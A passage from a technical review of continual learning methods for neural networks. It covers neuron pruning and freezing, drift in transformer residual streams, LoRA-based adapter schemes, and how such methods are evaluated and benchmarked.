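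*NORACL* (2026) adds hidden units as tasks arrive. Its mathematical analysis covers a limiting case in which the old weights stay fixed and the new units alone fit the new task. In this case, the old tasks are perfectly protected, but the new task gains nothing from the old features.

### Merging redundant neurons

A neuron wastes capacity if its output is always a fixed multiple of another neuron's. Suppose neuron Q in layer A always outputs twice as much as neuron P, and a neuron in layer B receives P with a weight of 0.3 and Q with a weight of 0.1. Its sum is 0.3P + 0.1 × 2P = 0.5P. Raising P's weight to 0.5 and deleting Q leaves this sum unchanged and frees Q.

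Two neurons are rarely exact copies, so merging them usually changes the network's old answers a little. Merging is safest just after training on a task, when the task's data is still available to measure the damage and repair it by fine-tuning. Merging neurons from much older tasks is risky, because they may respond alike on the current data but differently on data that is no longer available. In DEFT, at least, merging did little harm to the old task.

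Another option is to prevent duplicates from forming. *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019), a thesis, adds a penalty that discourages nearby neurons from being active together, based on inhibition between neighbouring cells in the brain. The penalty makes the network sparser and leaves room for later tasks. When a version of the penalty applied equally to all unimportant neurons, the network activated very few new neurons and mostly altered old ones to suit new tasks. A sparsity penalty that is too strong can therefore keep a new task from using the free capacity.

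### Releasing neurons from little-used tasks

A network can deliberately forget tasks that no longer matter. Ling and Bohn suggest either unfreezing the weights of a task that users seldom need, or lowering the accuracy that the task must keep, say from 95% to 70%, and pruning its weights again. Their proposal is conceptual, with no experiments. The second option also requires the old task's data for retraining and testing, which a continual learner normally doesn't have.

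A bigger difficulty is that later tasks may depend on the released neurons. In the running example, task 2 can be released without affecting task 1. This frees one neuron in A and three in B, and raises the number of free weights from 30 back to 60. Releasing task 1 would damage task 2, which uses task 1's features in both layers. The oldest tasks are therefore the hardest to remove, though they are often the most likely to be out of use. An algorithm could keep the old neurons that later tasks rely on and release the rest, but this frees fewer neurons when the tasks share more of them.

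### Letting frozen weights move a little

AdaHAT, the method that Wang, Bo and colleagues propose, lets new tasks change old weights slightly once room runs short. It multiplies each old weight's gradient by

$$\frac{r}{k+r},\qquad r=\frac{10^{-6}}{R+0.1}$$

where $k$ is the number of earlier tasks that use the weight and $R$ is the share of the unclaimed neurons that the current task is taking. When the network is full, $R$ is zero and $r$ is $10^{-5}$. A weight that one earlier task uses then gets about a hundred-thousandth of its gradient, and a weight that ten tasks use gets a millionth. Here are the results on the 20 permuted MNIST tasks, in percentage points apart from the average accuracy:

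| Method | Average accuracy | Backward transfer | New tasks compared with separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT, old weights frozen | 67.64% | −0.11 | −30.54 |
| AdaHAT, small changes allowed | 79.90% | −14.68 | −2.49 |
| HAT, old weights change freely | 48.83% | −49.68 | −3.14 |

AdaHAT lost 15 points on old tasks and gained 28 on new ones. That loss seems too large for such tiny multipliers. The likely cause is the optimiser, Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients and so undoes much of the scaling. If so, the right setting depends on the optimiser as well as on the tasks. Wang, Bo and colleagues also chose $10^{-6}$ by comparing results on 20 permuted MNIST tasks, but a system that receives its tasks one at a time couldn't make that comparison.

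Looser protection can sharply reduce average accuracy across tasks. In the survey's house-number test, a method that only penalises changes to important weights could not learn the new task until its penalty was halved. It then reached 88.4% on the house numbers, compared with 81.4% for HAT, but its average over all tasks fell from 60.4% to 35.9%.

### The criticism that pruning wastes capacity

Pietroń and colleagues argue that most pruning-based methods run out of capacity early because they prune every layer by the same percentage, even though some layers could be pruned more, and store only one value per weight. TinySubNets sets the percentage separately for each layer. It also stores weights in a few bits instead of 32, so the memory for one weight can hold separate values for different tasks.

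The table shows average accuracy and the memory used by the weights and masks. The TinySubNets results are for the version without stored examples.

| Method | Permuted MNIST: memory | Permuted MNIST: accuracy | CIFAR-100: memory | CIFAR-100: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | 96.4% | 96.3% | 81.0% | 72.6% |
| Winning SubNetworks | 77.7% | 96.4% | 99.1% | 76.4% |
| TinySubNets | 22.7% | 96.6% | 17.6% | 75.2% |

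TinySubNets needs much less memory for similar accuracy. Some of the saving comes from storing each weight in fewer bits, which would help any of these methods. That can't explain all of it, because Ada-QPacknet, an earlier method that also uses fewer bits per weight, still needed 78.6% memory on CIFAR-100.

The criticism concerns methods that prune single weights. It only partly fits the method of Golkar and colleagues, which stores one value per weight but already sets the penalty and threshold separately for each layer. Cutting weights also wastes capacity in a way that masks avoid. Pietroń and colleagues measure spare capacity as the share of weights that no task uses. In the running example this would be 69%, but 39 of those 69 weights are permanently cut, so only 30 can still learn.

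### The argument for reclaiming capacity

Even careful packing can't make a fixed pool of capacity last forever. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) object that isolation uses up a fixed pool and prevents later revision, while unlimited growth only postpones the problem. They argue that a continual learner should manage its own capacity within explicit limits on storage, model size and computation, deciding from its own experience when to add, compress or reassign capacity, and what to give up when it can't keep everything.

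The pruning loop falls short of this standard because someone has to tell it when a task ends, and it never reclaims a neuron after assigning it to a task. Han and colleagues' spiking network comes a little closer, since it returns redundant new neurons to a fixed pool, but its older neurons stay frozen. Continual backpropagation recycles units but doesn't protect old skills.

Meinert and colleagues write about agents that learn from rewards over an open-ended lifetime. For a system that will only ever learn a dozen tasks, a large enough fixed pool of neurons works well, and it guarantees that old knowledge is preserved, a guarantee that is lost if the system revises what it has learned. The guarantee is hard to combine with reclaiming neurons because, without old data, the system can't check what it would lose.

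Either way, tests need limits as tight as they recommend, so that the learner must reuse, compress or release something, because a large network can hide the problem. Ten permuted MNIST tasks that left 60% of the fullest layer free are therefore a weak test of how a method handles scarcity, and the small CIFAR network that ran out of free capacity after four tasks is a much better one.

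## Applying the method to residual networks and transformers

In residual networks and transformers, the method can't guarantee that outputs on old tasks stay the same. The algorithm can't cut the residual connections that carry signals between layers, so training on a new task can change the inputs to frozen neurons. Methods for these networks therefore either limit the changes or keep the original network fixed and manage capacity in small added modules.

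### The residual stream

A layer in a plain stack replaces its input with its output, whereas a block of layers in a residual network adds its output to its input. If the input is $X$ and the block computes $F(X)$ from it, the block passes on $X+F(X)$. The $X$ in this sum travels along a skip connection, which has no weights.

A transformer uses the same addition throughout. It splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Attention layers and feed-forward layers take turns updating these lists. An attention layer updates each token's list with information from other tokens. A feed-forward layer works on one token at a time. Its hidden neurons receive the token's list through one set of weights and send their outputs back through another. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) calls the running total the residual stream, which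 every attention and feed-forward layer reads from and adds to.

An algorithm can score and free the hidden neurons inside a feed-forward layer much as it would in a plain network. It can't easily free a dimension of the residual stream, because all the blocks share it. Mobahi and Bartlett point out that a residual block must output as many channels as it takes in, so that its input and output can be added. Neuron-by-neuron pruning therefore has to keep all of a block's output channels.

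### Why cutting does not isolate a frozen neuron

Take one position in the stream and a frozen neuron that reads it with a weight of 2. The token's starting value there is 1.0. An attention layer below adds 0.5, and free feed-forward neurons below add −0.3. Training on a new task changes these two contributions to 0.9 and 0.1:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Before: }&2\times(1.0+0.5-0.3)=2.4\\ \text{After: }&2\times(1.0+0.9+0.1)=4.0\\ \text{Change: }&4.0-2.4=1.6\end{aligned}$$

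The frozen neuron's own weight of 2 never changed. No weight leads directly from the free neurons to the frozen one, so the algorithm has no connection to cut. Setting the weight of 2 to zero would block the new task's contributions, but it would also block everything the old task needs from that position.

An algorithm could instead reserve some positions for the old task and stop later tasks from writing to them. It would have to divide the attention layers in the same way, and later tasks could still change the old neurons' inputs through normalisation. Many language models divide a token's whole list of values by its root-mean-square size before each layer. In a list of two, if the reserved position holds 3 and the free one holds 4, that size is 3.54, and a frozen neuron connected to the reserved position receives 0.85. If the new task raises the free position to 8, the neuron receives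 0.50. Masks like PackNet's avoid these problems, but they need a separate pass through the network for each task.

Small changes in a transformer's early layers can grow in later layers. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) measured how far a language model's internal values moved while a lookup table, read at layer 2, learned a sequence of tasks. On mathematics, the drift was zero at layer 1, 8.6% at layer 24 and 36.4% at layer 48. Although the feed-forward layers were frozen, median drift rose from 10.6% at their inputs to 19.7% at their outputs.

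### Where the disturbance comes from

Aguilar measured how much different parts of a transformer disturb its frozen neurons, using Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. After fine-tuning, attention accounted for 49% of the change in the frozen neurons' input sums and trainable feed-forward neurons for 27%. Another 24% came from frozen neurons in lower blocks, whose inputs had changed even though their weights were fixed.

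Freezing attention as well should have removed 43% of the squared disturbance if everything else had stayed the same. It reduced the loss of old-task accuracy by 57% to 68%, depending on how the weights were rounded. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but a larger effect makes sense because a change in one block also changes the outputs of later blocks.

With the paths open, choosing the right neurons to freeze helped little. On the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, freezing 40% of the feed-forward neurons left old-task accuracy at 0.384 when they were chosen by removal-value and 0.383 when they were chosen at random, compared with 0.356 after full fine-tuning. This matches Aguilar's VGG-8 result, where choosing neurons well stopped helping once their incoming connections were left open.

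### Deriving drift-value

Guarded Freezing, the policy Aguilar proposed in September 2026, uses removal-value where the algorithm can cut the incoming paths. Where it can't, the policy freezes the individual weights with the highest drift-value, which measures how much updating a weight would disturb later outputs.

Suppose part of a layer computes $y_i=\sum_j W_{ij}x_j$. Adding $\delta$ to the weight $W_{ij}$ changes $y_i$ by $\delta x_j$. If training changes all the weights by the same amount $\delta$, with independent random signs, the cross terms cancel on average and the expected squared change is

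$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta y_i)^2\big]=\delta^2\sum_j\mathbb{E}\big[x_j^2\big]$$

Each weight therefore contributes $\delta^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]$. The rest of the layer may magnify or shrink a change in $y_i$ before it reaches the stream. If $r_i^2$ is the average factor by which it multiplies the squared change, and $\delta^2$ drops out because it is the same for every weight, the score is

$$\pi_{ij}=r_i^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[x_j^2\big]$$

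For example, suppose two inputs have mean squares of 4 and 0.01, and two outputs have gains $r_i^2$ of 1 and 9. The weights from the first input score 4 and 36, while those from the second score 0.01 and 0.09. Freezing the highest-scoring half therefore freezes both weights from the first input.

In Qwen's feed-forward layers, each hidden neuron computes two sums, $G$ and $U$, and outputs $z=\text{silu}(G)\,U$, where silu is a smooth relative of ReLU. Changing $U$ by 1 changes the output by $\text{silu}(G)$, so the gain for weights into $U$ is $\mathbb{E}[\text{silu}(G)^2]$ times the squared length of the neuron's outgoing weights. Changing the weights into $U$ therefore has little effect if $\text{silu}(G)$ is nearly always close to zero. For weights into $G$, the factor $\mathbb{E}[\text{silu}(G)^2]$ is replaced by $\mathbb{E}[(\text{silu}'(G)\,U)^2]$, where $\text{silu}'$ is the slope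 of silu. The score for an outgoing weight is $\mathbb{E}[z^2]$.

The score doesn't include a weight's current size. Removing a zero weight on a very active input changes nothing, but training it could disturb the output a great deal. Pruning scores such as Wanda, which multiplies a weight's size by the typical size of its input, would rank that weight as least important.

The derivation rests on several assumptions:

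- All updates have the same size and independent signs. This roughly describes Adam, which rescales every step, but training tends to push related weights in coordinated directions.
- A weight's input and its downstream gain vary independently.
- The updates are small enough that their effects simply add up.
- Squared disturbance is a fair guide to the loss on the old task. This requires the model to start near a minimum of that loss, with similar curvature in all directions.

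None of these guarantees anything about accuracy, so experiments have to justify the score. In one, ranking weights by $\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]$ alone kept an accuracy of 0.492, against 0.500 for the full score, a gap within the noise. Ranking by gain alone kept 0.466. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from freezing the weights on very active inputs.

Computing the score takes one forward pass, for which Aguilar used 12 short English prompts. Random tokens worked equally well (0.503), so the score seems to need no data from old tasks.

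### Teaching a language model new facts

Aguilar fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 150 invented facts, such as the founding year of a made-up organisation, with four phrasings of each. Training ran for 40 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001, high enough to risk damaging the model's existing abilities. A fact counted as learned if the model ranked the right answer above nine wrong ones. Old-task accuracy was the lowest of the model's scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, where guessing gives about 0.25.

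The masks froze all the attention weights and 35.2% of each feed-forward matrix. That percentage comes from a quirk of 16-bit arithmetic. Near a weight of 0.04, the nearest storable values are about 0.00024 apart, so an update of 0.0001 rounds away to nothing. Aguilar estimated that ordinary rounding would freeze 35.2% of the feed-forward weights in this way. To compare the masks fairly, the main runs used random rounding, which preserves small updates on average. These are the averages over nine runs:

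| What stayed frozen | Old-task accuracy | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.577 | – |
| Nothing | 0.263 | 0.988 |
| Attention | 0.356 | 0.990 |
| Attention and a random mask | 0.426 | 0.994 |
| Attention and a Wanda mask | 0.458 | 0.987 |
| Attention and a drift-value mask | 0.502 | 0.990 |
| Attention and a Fisher mask | 0.511 | 0.989 |

Fisher scores a weight by the average square of its gradient, as elastic weight consolidation does, so it needs backward passes as well as forward ones. Its lead of 0.009 over drift-value is too small to be a real difference, and the two also tied on five other models. When Aguilar extended training to 160 epochs, drift-value led by 0.043 on Qwen2.5-1.5B but not on the three other models tested. Recomputing the Fisher scores every 20 epochs closed that gap.

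Full fine-tuning left the model barely above chance, and drift-value recovered about three quarters of the lost performance. Most of that recovery came from freezing attention and an arbitrary 35.2% of the feed-forward weights. Selecting which feed-forward weights to freeze, instead of freezing an arbitrary set, added the remaining 0.076.

A lower learning rate would have prevented much of the same forgetting. At half the rate, freezing attention alone lost only 0.088 of old-task accuracy, leaving the model at about 0.489, close to drift-value's result at the full rate. When a run at half the rate also froze 40% of the feed-forward neurons, the model still learned 99% of the facts. Ordinary rounding had a similar effect at the full rate, where freezing attention kept old-task accuracy at 0.498, a random mask at 0.536 and drift-value at 0.564.

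Aguilar found a rough rule that fits this pattern. Across 15 combinations of model, learning rate, rounding and mask size, drift-value's accuracy advantage over a random mask was 0.20 to 0.46 times the accuracy still lost after freezing attention. Choosing weights carefully is therefore worthwhile mainly when training is aggressive enough to cause a large loss of accuracy.

### Teaching an image model to recognise 3D shapes

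The second experiment used DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on images. Aguilar taught a small version with 29 million weights to recognise objects from point clouds, which are sets of points on an object's surface. The old task was classifying CIFAR-100 photographs, on which the model's initial accuracy was 0.728, compared with 0.01 for guessing. Training lasted 30 epochs at ten times the standard learning rate for the main network.

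| What stayed frozen | Image accuracy | Point-cloud accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.025 | 0.871 |
| Attention | 0.097 | 0.887 |
| Attention and a random 35.2% | 0.187 | 0.888 |
| Attention and 35.2% by drift-value | 0.440 | 0.882 |
| Attention and 50% by drift-value | 0.549 | 0.883 |
| All original weights, with new neurons added | 0.725 | 0.868 |

Drift-value retained more than twice as much image accuracy as a random mask of the same size, and the model learned the new task almost as well as with the random mask. At only three times the standard learning rate, drift-value's lead shrank to 0.009, which is within the noise.

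The last row of the table shows the best result. Aguilar widened every feed-forward layer by 10%, initialised the new neurons so that they didn't change the model's output, and trained them with the original weights frozen. The model lost almost none of its image accuracy and scored about a point lower on the new task. Unless the system switches the new neurons off for the old task, they still write to the shared stream, so the small loss in image accuracy is an experimental result without the guarantee that cutting connections gives in a plain network. Widening the layers also makes the network bigger.

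In both experiments, a model learns one new thing once, so they don't show how drift-value would perform over ten tasks, where each new mask would also have to protect everything learned since the start. Guarded Freezing has no pool of free neurons and no reinitialisation, so it can only protect more by freezing more. With half of the feed-forward weights frozen, Qwen3-0.6B learned 94.9% of the facts under drift-value and 98.9% under a random mask, and kept no more of its old accuracy. A small model may therefore have little room for a long sequence of tasks.

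### Pruning inside adapters

An alternative is to freeze the whole pretrained network and run the pruning loop inside small added modules. The usual module is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix:

$$\mathbf{y}=(W+BA)\,\mathbf{x}$$

If $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000, it has a million weights. With a rank of 8, $A$ is 8 by 1,000 and $B$ is 1,000 by 8, so together they have 16,000 weights. Each of the eight components works like a neuron without a ReLU, with a row of $A$ as its input weights and a column of $B$ as its output weights, so an algorithm can score, keep or free it.

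A common approach, described in *Latent-LoRA* (2026), gives every task its own adapter and freezes the earlier ones, so the adapters take up more memory with each task. If the system doesn't know the task at test time and adds all the adapters together, every adapter affects every input and the tasks interfere again. Dieudonné, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026), in *When One Adapter Speaks for Many*, found that adapters for different tasks overlap heavily. Their method learns when to reuse an old adapter, which cut the number of active adapters by 20% to 70% while matching or beating the accuracy of leading methods.

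In a mathematical model of two tasks, *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) finds that raising a LoRA adapter's rank helps the new task only until the rank matches that task's complexity, while forgetting of the old task keeps growing beyond that point. This is a reason to prune adapters even when memory is plentiful.

### Freeing ranks for the next task

Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Structured Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning*, come closest to the pruning loop. Their method, E²-LoRA, works on each adapted layer as follows:

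1. Train an adapter on the current task.
2. Rewrite it, without changing what it computes, so that its ranks run from the largest effect on the layer's output to the smallest. The effect, or energy, is a sum of squares measured on a small sample of the task's data.
3. When the next task arrives, keep the leading ranks that hold 99.99% of the energy and free the rest.
4. Let the new adapter write only in the freed output directions, and train only its $A$ matrix, starting from zero.

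If five ranks have energies of 90, 9, 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, the method keeps the first four and frees the last. Task $t$ also gets at least $1/t$ of the layer's output directions, and older tasks lose their weakest ranks if too few directions are free. In a layer with 768 outputs, this minimum is 77 directions for the tenth task and 16 for the fiftieth.

The energy of a freed rank equals the expected squared change in the layer's output on the old task, so the algorithm can measure the damage to that layer without old data. This only partly solves the problem of reclaiming capacity, because the energy doesn't measure the effect on accuracy. Adapters that write in separate directions also share the residual stream, so later layers can mix their outputs.

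Li and colleagues tested E²-LoRA in a vision transformer on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of everyday objects, with class-incremental testing. After 50 tasks it scored 78.58%, compared with 82.76% for training on all the classes together. Limiting each new task's share of the directions again improved accuracy, which was 77.90% with a fifth of them, 73.65% with a fiftieth and 68.52% with all of them.

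Part of E²-LoRA's accuracy comes from two added techniques, distillation from the previous model and retraining the classifier on artificial features of old classes. On ten tasks of car models, E²-LoRA scored 66.04% without them and 75.82% with both. O-LoRA, which only discourages overlap between adapters, scored 54.26% without them, so the way E²-LoRA allocates ranks seems to help on its own.

### Storing and recalling adapters

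*Neural Subspace Reallocation* (Yoon, 2026) compresses adapters and stores them for later use. Yoon freezes a pretrained ResNet-18, a small residual network for images, and attaches LoRA adapters of rank 8 to its stages and its classifier. Each task may use at most half of these groups of adapters. After each task, the algorithm halves the rank of the active adapters, keeping their strongest directions, and stores them with the task's classifier and a record of the groups the task used. When a new task arrives, the algorithm finds the most similar stored tasks and starts from their adapters.

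Yoon kept the bank fixed and compared rules for choosing which groups to activate. The tests used five CIFAR-100 tasks of 20 classes each, and a separate schedule in which earlier tasks came back. Recovery is the number of training batches a returning task needed to regain 97% of its original accuracy:

| Rule for choosing groups | Final accuracy | Backward transfer | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
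| Copy the most similar stored task | 43.7% | 0.0 | 0.0 batches |
| Take turns | 43.9% | −3.1 | 9.9 |
| Learned controller | 39.3% | −5.6 | 1.8 |
| Random | 36.6% | −7.5 | 3.6 |
| Largest gradients | 40.5% | −13.9 | 14.0 |

Copying the most similar task's groups did at least as well as a controller trained by reinforcement learning, so Yoon recommends the simpler rule. Removing the bank from the learned version raised its recovery time from 1.3 batches to 13.3. Yoon concludes that the stored adapters matter more than the rule that allocates them.

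That conclusion fits the numbers, but a saved copy of an adapter can hardly forget, so zero backward transfer is less impressive than it looks. The recovery test also assumes that an old task returns with fresh training data. When tasks didn't return, taking turns gave the same accuracy as copying. In a test with the learned controller, tasks failed to recover within 15 batches after a gap of one or three other tasks, but recovered in 10.3 batches after a gap of five or seven. This is hard to explain, because a stored copy should work equally well after any gap.

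The learned version also did well when trained on five very different image datasets one after another, with an accuracy of 66.5% and a backward transfer of −2.4 points. PEARL, another LoRA method, reached 64.6% and −3.3, a difference within the variation between runs. A rule based on gradients reached 58.1% and −21.8.

Each stored task takes 0.29 MB, or about 6.5 MB if the system also keeps example images to help protect old tasks. The number of active groups is capped, but the bank of stored tasks grows with every task. When Yoon limited the number of stored tasks, tasks still in the bank recovered within about five batches on average, while dropped tasks did not recover within 15. In preliminary tests with a stronger pretrained vision transformer, the method's advantage shrank because every task was already easy and simple rules did nearly as well.

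Selective freezing can protect old abilities better than adapters. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the same rounding for both methods, Aguilar found that LoRA kept an old-task accuracy of 0.572 and drift-value kept 0.625, while both learned the new facts almost equally well. On SmolLM2-1.7B, drift-value's old-task accuracy was 0.046 higher than LoRA's, but it learned about 10 percentage points fewer facts. An active LoRA module writes to the same residual stream as the original layers, so freezing the original weights doesn't preserve the old answers. Switching the module off for old tasks does preserve them, but the system must be able to identify the task.

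## Testing the result and comparing it with alternatives

When the system knows which task an input belongs to, pruning methods usually beat methods that only penalise changes to weights, mostly by a few points. Many tests lack the baselines that would show whether packing the tasks into one network was worthwhile. Pruning methods lose much of their accuracy when the system has to work out the task itself, because freezing and cutting connections doesn't teach the network to compare classes from different tasks.

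### What to measure

A fair test records the full accuracy matrix $R_{i,j}$, which gives the accuracy on every task after each stage of training. It also records each task's accuracy just before pruning, to separate the loss caused by pruning from any loss caused by later training. The loss from pruning is the graceful forgetting that the designer accepted. After the algorithm has frozen and cut the connections, accuracy shouldn't change at all, so any later loss means that new training is still affecting the old neurons.

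Golkar and colleagues measured the accuracy their wide CIFAR network lost to pruning separately from the accuracy it lost while learning later tasks. Accuracy on the first task dropped by less than 2% at pruning, then stayed the same while the network learned nine more tasks. They contrast this with an earlier method that overlays several networks in one set of weights. With that method, accuracy on the first task fell from about 72% to about 63% as the network learned four new tasks.

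Many papers give only the final average accuracy (ACC) and backward transfer (BWT). Together, these reveal how well the network did on each task just after learning it:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_{i,i}=\text{ACC}-\frac{T-1}{T}\,\text{BWT}$$

The three-task example from the first section had an ACC of 76.7% and a BWT of −23.5 points. The formula gives 76.7 + (2/3) × 23.5 = 92.3%, the average of the original accuracies of 95%, 92% and 90%. If the formula gives an implausibly high result for a published method, at least one of the method's ACC and BWT figures is wrong.

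### What to compare it with

These baselines help to interpret a method's accuracy:

- Separate networks, one per task. Full-size ones show how much accuracy the shared network gives up. Small ones with the same total number of weights as the shared network show whether sharing was worth the trouble.
- Joint training on all the tasks at once, which shows what a network of this size can learn.
- Frozen features, where the network learns the first task and later tasks train only new heads. A method that can't beat this has gained nothing from its free neurons.
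- Ordinary training with no protection, which shows how much there was to forget.

None of the tests described below includes all of these on the same tasks. Golkar and colleagues trained separate networks and a joint one to compare with their wide CIFAR network, but only after finishing their own method's runs, so that the results couldn't influence their choice of margin.

Joint training also involves choices that affect the result. The first task, CIFAR-10, had ten times as many images as each of the others. As a compromise, Golkar and colleagues put 50 images from CIFAR-10 and ten from each of the other tasks into every training batch. A larger share for CIFAR-10 would have favoured that task and hurt performance on the others.

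### Choosing settings without later tasks

*Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) argues against choosing a method's settings by their results on the whole sequence of tasks, because this search uses data from all the tasks, but a continual learner should see each task only once and in order.

In the method of Jung and colleagues, the setting that controls how strongly old weights are held in place was 1.5 for bird photographs, 400 for CIFAR-100 and 400,000 for a sequence of eight different datasets. Someone who received those eight datasets one at a time would have had little chance of guessing 400,000.

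Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, tested how well tuned settings carry over to different classes. They tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method on a sequence of tasks from one set of classes, then ran the best combination on a sequence with the same structure but different classes. Over more than 8,000 runs, most of the leading class-incremental methods failed to repeat their reported performance.

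Cha and Cho tested methods that store old images, grow the network or adapt a pretrained one. In one test, three recent methods did worse on the new classes than methods several years older. The most reliable method without a pretrained network was DER, but it adds parameters with every task. Cha and Cho did not test pruning methods, so their result gives reason to be suspicious of those methods but does not show how well they perform.

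*Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) describes a less demanding safeguard, which splits one data stream into a part for tuning and a part for the real run. The algorithm may make many passes over the tuning part but must learn from the other part in a single pass.

For the wide CIFAR network, Golkar and colleagues searched for new settings on every task, using only that task's validation data. Vahedifar and colleagues tuned on the first task only, which takes less compute but assumes that later tasks resemble it.

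Vahedifar and colleagues describe their protocol as in line with Cha and Cho's, but it is a weaker test because the tuning task comes from the same dataset as the later tasks. On CIFAR-100, they tuned the budget to 10% of the filters per task, which gave 76.19% accuracy with task labels, but in their discussion they highlight the 79.76% they got with a budget of 50%.

### The first comparisons

Golkar and colleagues' pruning method reached 98.42% accuracy on ten permuted MNIST tasks, compared with 98.48% for networks trained on one task each. Elastic weight consolidation had reached 97.0%, another weight penalty 97.2% and the overlaying method 97.6%. At these rates, pruning would make about 158 mistakes on 10,000 test images, separate networks 152 and elastic weight consolidation 300.

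Pruning nearly matched separate networks on permuted MNIST, but this benchmark is easy. Every task uses the same digits, and the network had far more neurons than it needed. Golkar and colleagues point out that they used one shared head, which is harder than giving each task its own. Even so, the system had to know the task to pick the right mask. The test was therefore not what van de Ven and colleagues call domain-incremental learning, in which the possible answers stay the same and the task is unknown.

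Jung and colleagues compared their method, AGS-CL, with several weight penalties and with HAT, which learns a mask for each task. The table shows average accuracy after the last task:

| Sequence | AGS-CL | Best rival | Elastic weight consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 64.1% | 61.5% | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 | 76.1% | 72.1% | 70.0% |
| 50 handwritten alphabets | 82.8% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
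| Bird photographs, 10 tasks | 81.9% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| Eight different datasets | 57.7% | 52.2% | 52.2% |

AGS-CL came first every time, but its leads on the alphabets and the birds are about the size of the variation between runs. Some of the other methods also seem to have failed outright. On the alphabets, HAT scored 5.5%, and elastic weight consolidation's results varied by 20 points between runs. The table doesn't include separate or joint training, so it isn't clear how much room for improvement remained.

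The gap was much larger in reinforcement learning. A network played eight Atari games one after another, for ten million steps each, without returning to earlier games. Jung and colleagues divided the reward on each game by the highest reward an unprotected network had reached on it, then added up the results. AGS-CL's final total was about three times that of the weight-penalty methods and about five times that of the unprotected network.

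AGS-CL's lead comes only partly from forgetting very little. It also learned three of the games much better than the unprotected network did. Adding up the ratios of reward to reference reward magnifies such gains, since a game on which a method earns four times the reference counts as much as four games on which it only matches it.

Gurbuz and Dovrolis then tested their sparse method, NISPA, on 20 CIFAR-100 tasks. Its average accuracy was 75.88%, compared with 70.96% for elastic weight consolidation, the strongest rival, although NISPA had only a tenth as many weights. Golkar and colleagues' method froze its convolutional layers too quickly in this test, and its average accuracy varied by 5.14 points between runs, compared with 1.30 for NISPA. The network had only 64 filters in each of its first two layers, so a method that freezes whole filters early has few left for later tasks.

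### The ImageNet comparison

In 2026, Vahedifar and colleagues tested SNV, which ranks filters by their Shapley values, in a much larger comparison. They divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet into 10, 20 or 50 tasks and trained a ResNet-18 on them. The table shows final average accuracy for five methods that store no old images. NFL+ is an earlier method from the same group that freezes more of the network as tasks accumulate, and synaptic intelligence is a weight penalty.

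| Method | Task known: 10 tasks | 20 | 50 | Task unknown: 10 tasks | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNV | 57.82% | 50.45% | 40.18% | 41.30% | 34.20% | 25.60% |
| NFL+ | 51.36% | 45.80% | 37.20% | 38.42% | 31.50% | 22.40% |
| Winning SubNetworks | 48.73% | 43.20% | 35.40% | – | – | – |
| NISPA | 46.80% | 40.60% | 32.50% | 29.40% | 22.30% | 14.50% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 39.82% | 33.40% | 24.60% | 9.68% | 7.15% | 4.50% |

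SNV led the other methods in every column. When the task was known, its lead over NFL+ shrank from 6.5 points with 10 tasks to 3 points with 50 tasks.

SNV's accuracy fell from 57.82% to 40.18% with 50 tasks, even though each task had only 20 classes instead of 100. Choosing among fewer classes should be easier, and guessing would score 5% instead of 1%. SNV forgot nothing when it was given the task's identity, so it must have learned each task less well in the first place. Later tasks probably had too few free filters, and each task had fewer images from which to learn new ones. Training a separate network for each task would have shown how much accuracy was missing, but Vahedifar and colleagues compare SNV only with joint training and ordinary training.

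How SNV compares with methods that store old images depends on how many images they may keep. When the task was unknown, these methods could store 20,000 images, or 20 per class. On ten tasks, DyTox, a transformer that adds a small module for each task, reached 40.15%, while iCaRL and DER++ reached only 12.45% and 14.20%. When the task was known, the methods could store only 200 images, or one for every five classes, but DyTox still beat SNV on ten tasks, with 59.40%.

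The computing costs for ten tasks with the task unknown were:

| Method | Training time | Graphics memory | Time per test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | 19 hours | 4.8 GB | 2.5 ms |
| NFL+ | 38 hours | 5.0 GB | 2.7 ms |
| SNV | 47 hours | 5.1 GB | 2.5 ms |
| NISPA | 48 hours | 5.4 GB | 2.8 ms |
| iCaRL | 64 hours | 5.7 GB | 4.5 ms |
| DyTox | 95 hours | 14.3 GB | 11.2 ms |

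The strongest practical argument for SNV is that it comes close to DyTox in half the training time, with about a third of the memory and no stored images. Elastic weight consolidation needs even fewer resources, but it scored 7.53%.

### Figures that do not fit together

Vahedifar and colleagues report two accuracies for SNV on ten ImageNet tasks with the task unknown: 41.30% in the main comparison and 39.42% in the table of computing costs. The lower figure matches their accuracy matrix, in which SNV's accuracy after the last task ranged from 21.2% on the first task to 65.6% on the tenth and averaged 39.43%. With the lower figure, SNV's lead over NFL+ falls from 2.88 points to 1.0, well within the variation between NFL+'s runs, and DyTox is slightly ahead of SNV.

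The same matrix contradicts the backward transfer of −0.05 that the main comparison gives for SNV. Accuracy on the first task fell from 78.0% to 21.2%, and the average change over the first nine tasks is −32.4 points. That is fairly close to the −37.78 given for NFL+ in the main comparison, which wrongly suggests that SNV barely forgets while NFL+ forgets a great deal.

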